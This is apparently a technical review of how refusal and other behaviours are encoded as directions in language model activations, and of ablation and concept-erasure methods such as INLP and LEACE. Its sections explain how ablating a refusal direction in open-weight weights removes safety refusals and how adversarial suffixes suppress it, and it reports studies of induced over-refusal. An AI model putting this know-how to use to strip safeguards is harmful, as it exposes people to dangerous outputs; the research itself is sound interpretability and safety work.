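# Single directions or subspaces: how refusal and harmful behaviours are encoded in language models, and what ablation removes

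## Directions, subspaces and ablation

Directional ablation changes how a language model behaves by removing one component from the vectors the model computes as it processes text. Researchers have used it mostly on refusal, chat models' trained tendency to decline harmful requests, and have tried related edits on toxic language, flattery and other traits. The method requires no retraining, only access to the model's internals, which anyone has for an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published). The mathematics is simple linear algebra, but the method depends on the large empirical assumption that a behaviour corresponds to one or a few directions in the space of those vectors.

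Researchers disagree about how far that assumption holds. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that deleting one direction largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests. Later studies have found several directions that have this effect, behaviours that one direction cannot control, or behaviours that return after ablation.

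### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. This space has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

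In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to this vector. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" to it by adding the output of another matrix. What one layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative.

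If we rotated the whole activation space and every matrix to match, the model would produce the same text. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction d is a vector of length one. The dot product d·h (multiply matching entries and add the results) measures how far an activation h extends along d.

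The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction represented gender. The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version is false; for example, models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

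Whether refusal "is" a direction could depend on what one counts as refusal. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case, an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones in the model's activations with 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the categories were "my disc" and "your disc" instead. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

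### Difference in means and steering

The simplest way to get a candidate direction is the difference in means. Run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on a contrasting set that does not. Record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean on the first set) − (mean on the second set)

Dividing r by its length gives the direction d. The length of r is the distance between the two averages.

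For refusal, the two sets are usually harmful and harmless instructions, so r reflects whatever differs on average between them, which may not be refusal. Arditi and colleagues concede that their "refusal direction" might represent something like harm or danger.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, h′ = h + αd, with a positive α to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it. It is attractive because it usually needs less data than further training, takes little compute to run and leaves the model's parameters unchanged (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

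### Directional ablation

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation measures what is there and removes exactly that:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

For example, if h = (3, 4, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along d is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 5. Subtracting 5d = (3, 4, 0) from h leaves (0, 0, 1).

Steering with α = −5 would have given the same result for this activation. The two methods differ on an activation with no component along d, such as (0, 0, 1). Ablation leaves it unchanged, while steering moves it to (−3, −4, 1), which may be far from any activation the model produced in training. Arditi and colleagues found a similar difference in practice, where subtracting the refusal vector damaged the models' predictions on harmless text more than ablating it did.

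Suppose that a later layer reads the stream along w = (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) and triggers the behaviour when w·h reaches a threshold. Ablation reduces w·h from 5.5 to 0.5, a fall of more than 90%. This removes the behaviour if the threshold is 3, but not if it is 0.4, because w also has a nonzero third coordinate, which d lacks. This can easily happen when the prompts used to find d differed only in the first two coordinates and some other kind of prompt differs in the third.

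Ablation sets the component along d to zero, which is also a somewhat arbitrary value. If ordinary harmless activations have a component of 2 along d, ablation gives them a value that harmless text does not normally produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, and attributes this to the mismatch. One alternative, called mean ablation, is to set the component to its average over some reference prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) discusses mean ablation for whole parts of a model, where zero is just as arbitrary.

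The extension to several directions is short. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace that the directions span, and let I be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Then

h′ = (I − P)h

With one direction, P is ddᵀ (the matrix that turns h into d(d·h)), which gives the earlier formula. With several directions at right angles to each other, P is the sum of their ddᵀ matrices. If the directions overlap, using this sum removes the shared part twice. For example, if a = (1, 0, 0) and d is the same as before, h has components 3 and 5 along them. Subtracting both components from h gives (−3, 0, 1), while subtracting the correct projection gives (0, 0, 1). Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use a general formula for P that corrects for the overlap.

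Ablating a larger subspace removes more of the behaviour, but also more unrelated information. In the example, ablating (0, 0, 1) as well as d would reduce the reading along w to zero, but it would also set the whole activation to zero. In one of the two models that Wang and colleagues tested, ablating three or five directions began to make the answers incoherent.

### Building the projection into the weights

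Ablation as described so far happens while the model runs. One can get the same result by editing the weights once. Let x be the residual stream just before a layer writes to it, z the layer's internal vector, and W the matrix that turns z into the layer's contribution. The stream afterwards is x + Wz. Ablating d at that point gives

(I − ddᵀ)(x + Wz) = (I − ddᵀ)x + (W − ddᵀW)z

If x already has nothing along d, the first term on the right is simply x, and the whole becomes

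x + W′z, with W′ = W − ddᵀW

So the edited matrix produces the ablated stream directly. The condition on x holds at every layer if it holds at the start and no layer breaks it. The edit therefore has to cover every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the tokens' starting vectors. Constant terms (biases) that a layer adds to its output need the same projection. Arditi and colleagues give this proof. Each column of W is a vector that the layer can add to the stream, and weight ablation does to each column what directional ablation did to h, so a column (3, 4, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1). For a subspace, the edited matrix is W′ = (I − P)W.

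A steering offset c cannot be folded into these matrices. That would require a matrix W′ with W′z = Wz + c for every z, but setting z = 0 gives 0 = c, so no such matrix exists unless the offset is zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on this basis between a projection, which the weight matrices can absorb, and a constant offset, which they cannot. If a layer has a bias term, the offset can be added there instead, as Arditi and colleagues point out.

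Run-time ablation and weight editing compute the same thing, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) distinguishes them by threat model. Run-time ablation requires control of the running system, whereas a weight edit is a lasting change. Every copy of the edited model file contains it, and anyone who trains the model further starts from the edited weights.

### Safeguards, harms and how to count them

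Ablating a direction d is the same operation whatever behaviour d represents, but its effect on safety depends on the behaviour. Ablating refusal removes a safeguard, while ablating toxicity reduces harm. "Recovery", the return of a suppressed behaviour, is therefore welcome for refusal and unwelcome for toxicity.

Models also refuse harmless requests, so describing refusal takes two rates. The compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports practically no correlation (r = −0.032) between unsafe answers to toxic prompts and over-refusal across 21 open-weight models. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones.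 Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

An intervention can improve one rate while worsening another. In *OPIUM* (2026), adding a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered its compliance rate from 32.50% to 14.06%, but also lowered the rate of full answers to benign prompts from 56.29% to 38.36%.

Deciding whether a model has answered a request can be difficult. A simple method searches for phrases such as "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues show an ablated model that opens with a refusal phrase and then gives the harmful outline, and another that, asked to prove the Earth is flat, explains that it is round. Because phrase matching misjudges such responses, they also report a score from a classifier that detects harmful content. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight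 automatic evaluators on identical outputs from two Llama models. All eight rated refusal-direction ablation far more effective than GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 58.1 to 91.0 percentage points. Two evaluators also disagreed about which Llama model resisted GCG better. The choice of evaluator therefore probably can't explain a jump in compliance from almost nothing to 80%, but it could explain a five-point difference between two ablation methods.

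Some newer commercial systems also block requests with a filter outside the model, which ablation inside the model would not affect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one set of borderline prompts, a provider-side filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, while the model itself wrote a refusal to only another 6.2%. Most of the combined refusal rate therefore came from the filter and not from the model's activations.

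### Two questions and the evidence that bears on them

The dispute over ablation comes down to how many directions a behaviour occupies, and whether removing them lasts.

"Refusal is one direction" can mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, that no other direction could do this, or that nothing about refusal is encoded anywhere else. Experiments usually support only the first claim. If adding a direction produces the behaviour, then that direction is sufficient in that context. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the addition may have bypassed whatever computation normally produces the feature, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that other pathways may be equally sufficient.

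If ablating a direction stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that direction, at least for the prompts tested, but the activation may still contain the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y). Ablating the first coordinate breaks a later layer that reads it, yet a fresh probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can still read y from the second. In a small transformer that tracked the nesting of brackets, ablating the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, while a refitted probe still scored 100%. Jiang's models were small and had nothing to do with refusal, but the two-coordinate argument does not depend on the model's size or task, and the check requires fitting only one more probe.

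A probe can show that information can be decoded from a site in a model, but not that the model uses it there. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore treats decodability as merely descriptive.

If a behaviour persists after a direction is ablated, the direction may be irrelevant, or it may be one of several directions that carry the behaviour. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers with single features instead of ablating them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly concludes that a null result from a weight edit is not by itself evidence that a component is unimportant.

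Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the dimension of the smallest subspace that gives reliable control, beyond which extra directions add little. Refusal of harmful requests needed one dimension in both models they tested. That direction is not unique, because different ways of constructing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. They could not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as declining a physics question because the prompt says to refuse everything, even with five dimensions. This could mean that general refusal is spread across many dimensions, or that the method chose the wrong five directions.

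A test straight after the edit cannot show whether removal lasts. Researchers have to keep the ablation in place and look for other prompts or other parts of the model that bring the behaviour back, or train the edited model further and measure again. Inspecting the weights cannot replace these tests. Glass and colleagues found that refusal could return after ordinary training while the edit that had suppressed it stayed almost entirely intact.

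## Mathematical results on counting directions and erasing concepts

The dispute over refusal directions repeats an older one about gender in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent single words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main directions among those differences, and set the components of neutral words along those directions to zero. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that such edits only hid the bias and left the gender information in the vectors, as *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) recounts. Ravfogel and colleagues attributed this to the small number of hand-picked directions, and proposed learning the directions from data and removing as many as necessary.

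### Iterative null-space projection

Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors. The classifier depends on a vector x only through the dot product w·x, where w is its list of weights. INLP then ablates the direction w from every vector, which makes the classifier useless. (The name comes from the classifier's null space, the set of vectors with w·x = 0.) A new classifier, trained on the projected vectors, may still be able to predict the concept. If so, INLP removes its direction too, and repeats the process until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one more dimension.

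Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on embeddings of male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after it. A small neural network, which is not restricted to linear rules, still had 85.0% accuracy after the edit. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions at right angles to each other span the gender subspace.

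*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applied INLP to refusal and recovered 22 directions. Suppressing only the first few was often enough to make a model comply with requests about fraud, economic harm or cyberattacks, while requests involving physical harm or harassment required suppressing more. This difference between categories is a finding about behaviour, but it's much less clear what the number 22 measures.

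### Five quantities called "dimension"

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, separate five quantities that people report under the one name:

- The **generating dimension** is the number of hidden variables that determine the label in the process that produced the data.
- The **sufficient linear dimension** is the smallest number of dot products with the activation that keep everything the activation reveals about the label.
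- The **cross-covariance rank** is the number of independent directions in which the activation correlates linearly with the label. For a label expressed as a single number, it is at most one.
- The **iterative erasure count** is the number of rounds that a method such as INLP completes before its stopping rule applies.
- The **linear guarding rank** is the smallest number of dimensions that a linear edit has to remove to meet some stated standard of erasure.

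The steering dimensionality that Wang and colleagues measured for refusal is a sixth quantity because it counts directions by their effect on the model's output.

A two-dimensional example shows how the iterative count can differ from the others. Let S and N be independent normal random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the label be the sign of S. Suppose a model stores the pair as x = (S + N, N).

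The best linear classifier reads along w = (1, −1), because (S + N) − N = S. Removing that direction orthogonally leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to

(S + N) + N = S + 2N

The remaining component, S + 2N, still contains S. Its covariance with S is 1 and its variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Guessing the sign of S from the sign of S + 2N would be right about 65% of the time. A second classifier therefore beats chance, so INLP removes a second direction, which leaves nothing of x and brings the count to two.

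If the model stores (S, N) instead, the classifier reads along (1, 0), removing that direction leaves N, and the count is one. Yet the two versions hold the same information, because adding or subtracting the second coordinate converts one into the other. In both, one variable generates the label and one dot product recovers it.

One removed dimension is also enough to erase S in both, provided that we drop the requirement that the projection be orthogonal. Consider the edit

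x′ = x − u(w·x)

where w is the direction that reads S and u is the direction along which S was written. Ordinary directional ablation uses the same vector for both jobs. An oblique projection allows them to differ. For (S + N, N), we have w = (1, −1) and u = (1, 0), so w·x = S and the result is (N, N). For (S, N), both vectors are (1, 0) and the result is (0, N). Neither result depends on S. The orthogonal removal failed because it subtracted along (1, −1), when S had been added along (1, 0).

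Jin and colleagues prove the general version, in which the stored pair is (S + aN, N). The count is one if a = 0 and two otherwise, while the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank stay at one. When a is small, the second classifier barely beats chance, so a practical stopping rule might still stop at one. The discrepancy can also be much larger. In an eight-dimensional simulation with a target that needed two directions, the method removed two in the original coordinates. It removed all eight in each of 50 versions with axes stretched unequally by a factor of three, and did the same at larger factors.

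A count of directions can exceed the number of underlying variables even in a trained model's own coordinates. A model that stores one variable as (S + N, N), in the only coordinates it has, gives a count of two. Activations contain many correlated features, so a count of 22 for refusal is compatible with far fewer underlying variables. There are still some grounds for counting in the model's own coordinates. Jin and colleagues accept such a count as a legitimate measurement of a stated procedure, and rotations leave it unchanged. A shear would also generally change the model's behaviour, because most current language models divide each activation by its length before a layer uses it, and shears, unlike rotations, do not preserve lengths.

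Sampling error also inflates the count of directions. In another of their simulations, only one of 1,024 coordinates determined the label. After removal of the difference in means estimated from 100 examples, a new linear classifier still had an AUROC of 0.881. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the difference was estimated from 8,000 examples, the AUROC fell to 0.572. A researcher with only the 100 examples could easily have mistaken the remaining signal for a second direction.

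The later rounds of INLP may do little that is specific to the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with one projection along a difference in means. This achieved about the same linear guarding as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbourhoods of unrelated words less. INLP scored better on one standard bias test, but most of its effects appeared after it had already achieved linear guarding, so the extra rounds probably were not removing subtler traces of gender.

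### LEACE and equal averages

A single projection can do this because linear guardedness only requires every class to have the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal.

If every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than the best constant output. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. The losses used to train such classifiers are convex, so the loss at an average output is never more than the average of the losses. The classifier would therefore do at least as well if we replaced each activation with its class average. When the class averages are equal, this replacement turns every input into the same point, so the classifier gives the same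 output for all of them.

For a yes-or-no concept, an edit only has to make the two class means equal to achieve linear guardedness. If r is the difference between the means, an edit of the form x′ = Px + b does this exactly when Pr = 0, so it needs to remove only one direction. With k classes, the means can differ in at most k − 1 independent directions, so an edit needs to remove at most k − 1. Directional ablation along r, the standard edit in refusal research, satisfies Pr = 0 and therefore gives linear guardedness for the prompts, layer and token position used to compute r.

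Many edits meet the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P now stands for the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts μ from the activation, whitens the result, picks out the part that correlates with the label, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the original activation. An activation equal to μ is left unchanged, as in mean ablation.

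For a yes-or-no concept, if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − r · [rᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [rᵀΣ⁻¹r]

LEACE is the oblique edit described earlier. It subtracts a multiple of r, using the component of x along Σ⁻¹r to set the amount, which corrects for correlations between features. In the example with x = (S + N, N), r points along (1, 0) and Σ⁻¹r along (1, −1), so LEACE returns (N, N), with an average squared change of 1. Orthogonal ablation of r also removes S, but it returns (0, N), with an average squared change of 2. The two rounds of INLP return (0, 0), with an average squared change of 3.

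The difference in the number of dimensions removed is larger when there are more classes. *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech categories (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of BERT, an early language model, by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the categories better than chance.

Two edits with the same guarantee can also affect behaviour quite differently. The same work erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how well the model still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The unedited model scored 0.69, and removing random subspaces of the same size did not change this. LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older eraser that also guarantees linear guardedness, but doesn't correct for correlations, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing tokens by their frequency alone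 (2.90). Using only the older eraser would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model relies on part of speech. For the same reason, a drop in refusal after an orthogonal ablation may be partly due to damage to correlated features.

### Why a difference in means cannot reveal a dimension

Subtracting one average activation from another always gives a single vector, however the model computes the behaviour. Finding one direction this way is therefore no evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, even if ablating that direction stops refusal.

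Suppose a model places harmless prompts at (0, 0), requests for weapons at (2, 0) and requests for help with fraud at (0, 2), and the harmful set has equal numbers of weapons and fraud requests. The harmful average is (1, 1), so r = (1, 1). Ablating that direction moves the weapons requests to (1, −1) and the fraud requests to (−1, 1), and leaves harmless prompts at (0, 0). Both averages are now (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded.

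They have lost very little information, though. A rule that calls a prompt harmful whenever its first coordinate isn't zero would classify every prompt correctly. A linear classifier trained only to separate weapons requests from harmless ones would also succeed. A later layer that reads the first coordinate still receives half its former signal from weapons requests, which may be enough to trigger refusal.

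A search for several directions therefore has to use more than one contrast. Some studies of refusal find directions by optimisation and have reported concept cones, which are sets of directions whose non-negative combinations all control the behaviour. Some work on toxicity applies singular value decomposition, which extracts the main directions from a collection of vectors.

### What linear guardedness leaves open

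The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers predicting the concept across the whole dataset used to fit the eraser. The concept can become predictable again with a nonlinear classifier, on new data, or within a subset of the original data.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how well nonlinear classifiers can recover attributes erased by LEACE. They applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models on photographs of faces, erasing attributes such as smiling, for 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. So the linear guarantee held fairly well on new data, but nonlinear classifiers could still recover most of the information. A transformer's layers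 are also nonlinear, so in principle they could use it too.

The second gap appears within groups. He et al. erased the presence of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays. Tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung, and the embeddings were meant to remain useful for diagnosing that condition. After LEACE, images with and without tubes had the same average embedding. But a larger share of the images with tubes show a collapsed lung, which makes the averages differ if the embedding still separates the diagnoses. For the overall averages to match, images with and without tubes must differ in the opposite direction among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. prove that no edit that preserves a linear signal for the diagnosis can achieve linear guardedness both overall and within each diagnosis.

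In their data, the best attackers that were also given the diagnosis detected a tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771 after erasure, compared with 0.870 before. Logistic regression, a linear method, reached 0.606. Some of that was sampling error, but logistic regression still scored 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other when they fitted the eraser to the test images. Similarly, if harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, a refusal ablation that equalises their overall averages may leave them linearly separable within a single topic.

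A third gap appears when a later step chooses among more than two options. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) study classifiers that compute a linear score for each option and turn the scores into probabilities. "Log-linear guardedness" means that no such classifier can predict the concept directly from the edited activations. They prove that, when this holds, the output of a classifier trained for another task with two options cannot reveal the concept either, under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities the classifier may output.

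A linear classifier with four options can recover a concept from guarded data. Suppose the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers of examples at each point. The examples with the concept and those without it both average to (0, 0), so the data are guarded. A four-way classifier with one weight vector pointing at each point always picks the correct point, and the point determines whether the concept is present. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear.

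They tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, after a linear eraser had removed gender. Classifiers with four to eight options, trained specifically to expose gender, recovered it almost completely. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed much less about gender. Recovery is therefore possible, though an ordinary model may not do it. The linearity of a language model's final layer does not rule out recovery either, contrary to earlier arguments, because the layer's scores feed a choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

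Later layers can also rebuild a linear signal from what an edit leaves behind. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE after the first block of a transformer to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. A linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance in that measure before the edit, and a refitted probe explained practically none afterwards. After the attention part of the next block, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited run. The edit also reduced how well probes could predict redshift, which it was not meant to affect, and about half of that loss persisted to the end of the encoder. Editing every layer, as both LEACE's "concept scrubbing" and the usual refusal ablation do, prevents later layers from rebuilding the signal in this way, but only for the linear signal that each edit targets.

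Edits that shrink a component without deleting it give no guardedness. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a new linear classifier can compensate for such an edit by changing its weights. For example, if an edit divides one coordinate by 100, the classifier can multiply its weight on that coordinate by 100. Steering with a constant vector may well change what a model does, but it also erases nothing, because a classifier can undo the shift by adjusting its constant term.

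### Nonlinear erasers

Researchers have also tried to build erasers that defeat nonlinear classifiers. Early attempts mapped the activations into a much larger space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features, so a classifier that is nonlinear in them can still find the concept. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the edited activations and the concept. For suitable settings, that measure is zero only if the two are independent.

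*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which seeks an orthogonal projection onto a subspace where the whole distribution of activations, not only the average, is the same for each class. On the BERT biographies, a nonlinear classifier could predict gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. LEOPARD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55.9% by keeping only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions kept, gender and profession accuracy were both 54.1%.

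Erasing gender, a two-valued concept, from BERT's representations thus requires removing one dimension to defeat linear classifiers and, with this method, about 600 to defeat nonlinear ones. The guarding rank depends on which classifiers the edit has to defeat, so neither figure is the single dimension count for gender in BERT.

Much of the damage seems to come from using only projections. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation into a code and a second to reconstruct the activation from the code and the concept label. The second network receives the label separately, so the code doesn't have to contain it. The training penalises reconstruction error and any dependence between the code and the label. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the label, the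 code keeps everything in the activation except the concept. The proof assumes that the remaining information is itself independent of the concept, which is rarely true of real data and clearly false for gender and profession. On the BERT biographies, their method still reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it was given the profession labels.

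No erasure method is likely to stop every possible classifier from recovering a concept. *LEACE* conjectures that this is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since in the worst case an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

Changing a model's behaviour may also not require hiding a concept from every classifier. Simai and colleagues used their networks to steer Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text by converting each final-layer activation from "toxic" to "non-toxic". This reduced average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a constant vector instead reduced it to 0.076, though the text was slightly less fluent and strayed slightly further from the prompt. The nonlinear method was therefore only slightly better at changing what the model wrote, although it had been much better at hiding gender from classifiers.

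## Refusal experiments with directions averaged from prompts

### One direction in 13 chat models

Research on refusal directions mostly starts from the 2024 experiments by Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and all are now several generations old.

For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at each template token after the instruction (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), which gave many candidate vectors. Using separate prompts, they then chose the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour little.

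In tests on new prompts, the unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token largely stopped the refusals, and a safety classifier flagged many of the answers as unsafe. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

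Weight ablation had small side effects. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, scores for the largest model in each family changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. However, all five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these topics are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

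The effect of ablation also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. After weight ablation, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so even in the original experiments one direction did not control every refusal. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's does not, but further tests suggested that the wording alone did not explain the difference.

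Arditi and colleagues also studied refusal without editing the model. They appended an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to stop refusals, to harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length had little effect. The attention heads (parts of a layer that copy information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This is useful evidence that the direction takes part in ordinary refusals, although they tried only one suffix on one model.

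They call the work an existence proof. It showed that each model has a direction with these effects, but not that this direction is the only one.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and no model can answer a question that leaves out necessary details. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories cover harmful content, unqualified professional advice and other policy matters. Two cover requests that need abilities the model lacks, including requests that treat it as human, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last category comes from XSTest, a dataset that pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound similar.

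For each category, they computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

On Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Hate speech and help with crime had a similarity of 0.92, while incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with general safety and −0.06 with XSTest. Fresh samples of prompts from the same source gave average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for missing abilities or information.

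The categories' directions could differ only because their prompts cover different topics. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by topic and found that every category spans many topics. They also rewrote prompts to elicit a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then rebuilt the direction and added it to Gemma. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests for abilities the model lacks, refusals that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects, raising safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no measurable effect. The directions probably reflect the reason for refusing, but this experiment is only modest evidence for that.

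### Adding any of them causes refusal

Joad and colleagues then added each direction and counted refusals on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The unsteered model refused half of each group. At the strength used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of benign ones. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

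Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, so weaker steering is more informative. At 30% of full strength, over-refusal on Gemma ranged from 38% with several of the directions for missing abilities or information to 82% with the direction for professional advice.

Much of this difference seems to come from how strongly each direction acts at a given setting. At the 30% setting, the crime direction produced 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal. The direction from requests that treat the model as human needed twice that strength to reach 66% over-refusal, where it produced 100% refusal, so the two directions offer roughly the same trade-off. The weakest setting is harder to interpret because it gave over-refusal rates of only 20 to 29%, well below the 50% expected on the test set without steering, and Joad and colleagues do not explain the drop.

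The choice of direction more clearly affected how the model refused. In a sample of 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI when given the direction from requests that treat the model as human, and cited harm or ethics when given the general safety direction. The link between direction and style was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced safety-style refusals (48% and 64%).

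### Shared and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have such similar effects. These networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, plus an unexplained remainder. They looked for features active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features for a category gave much the same trade-off as before, while random features had far weaker effects.

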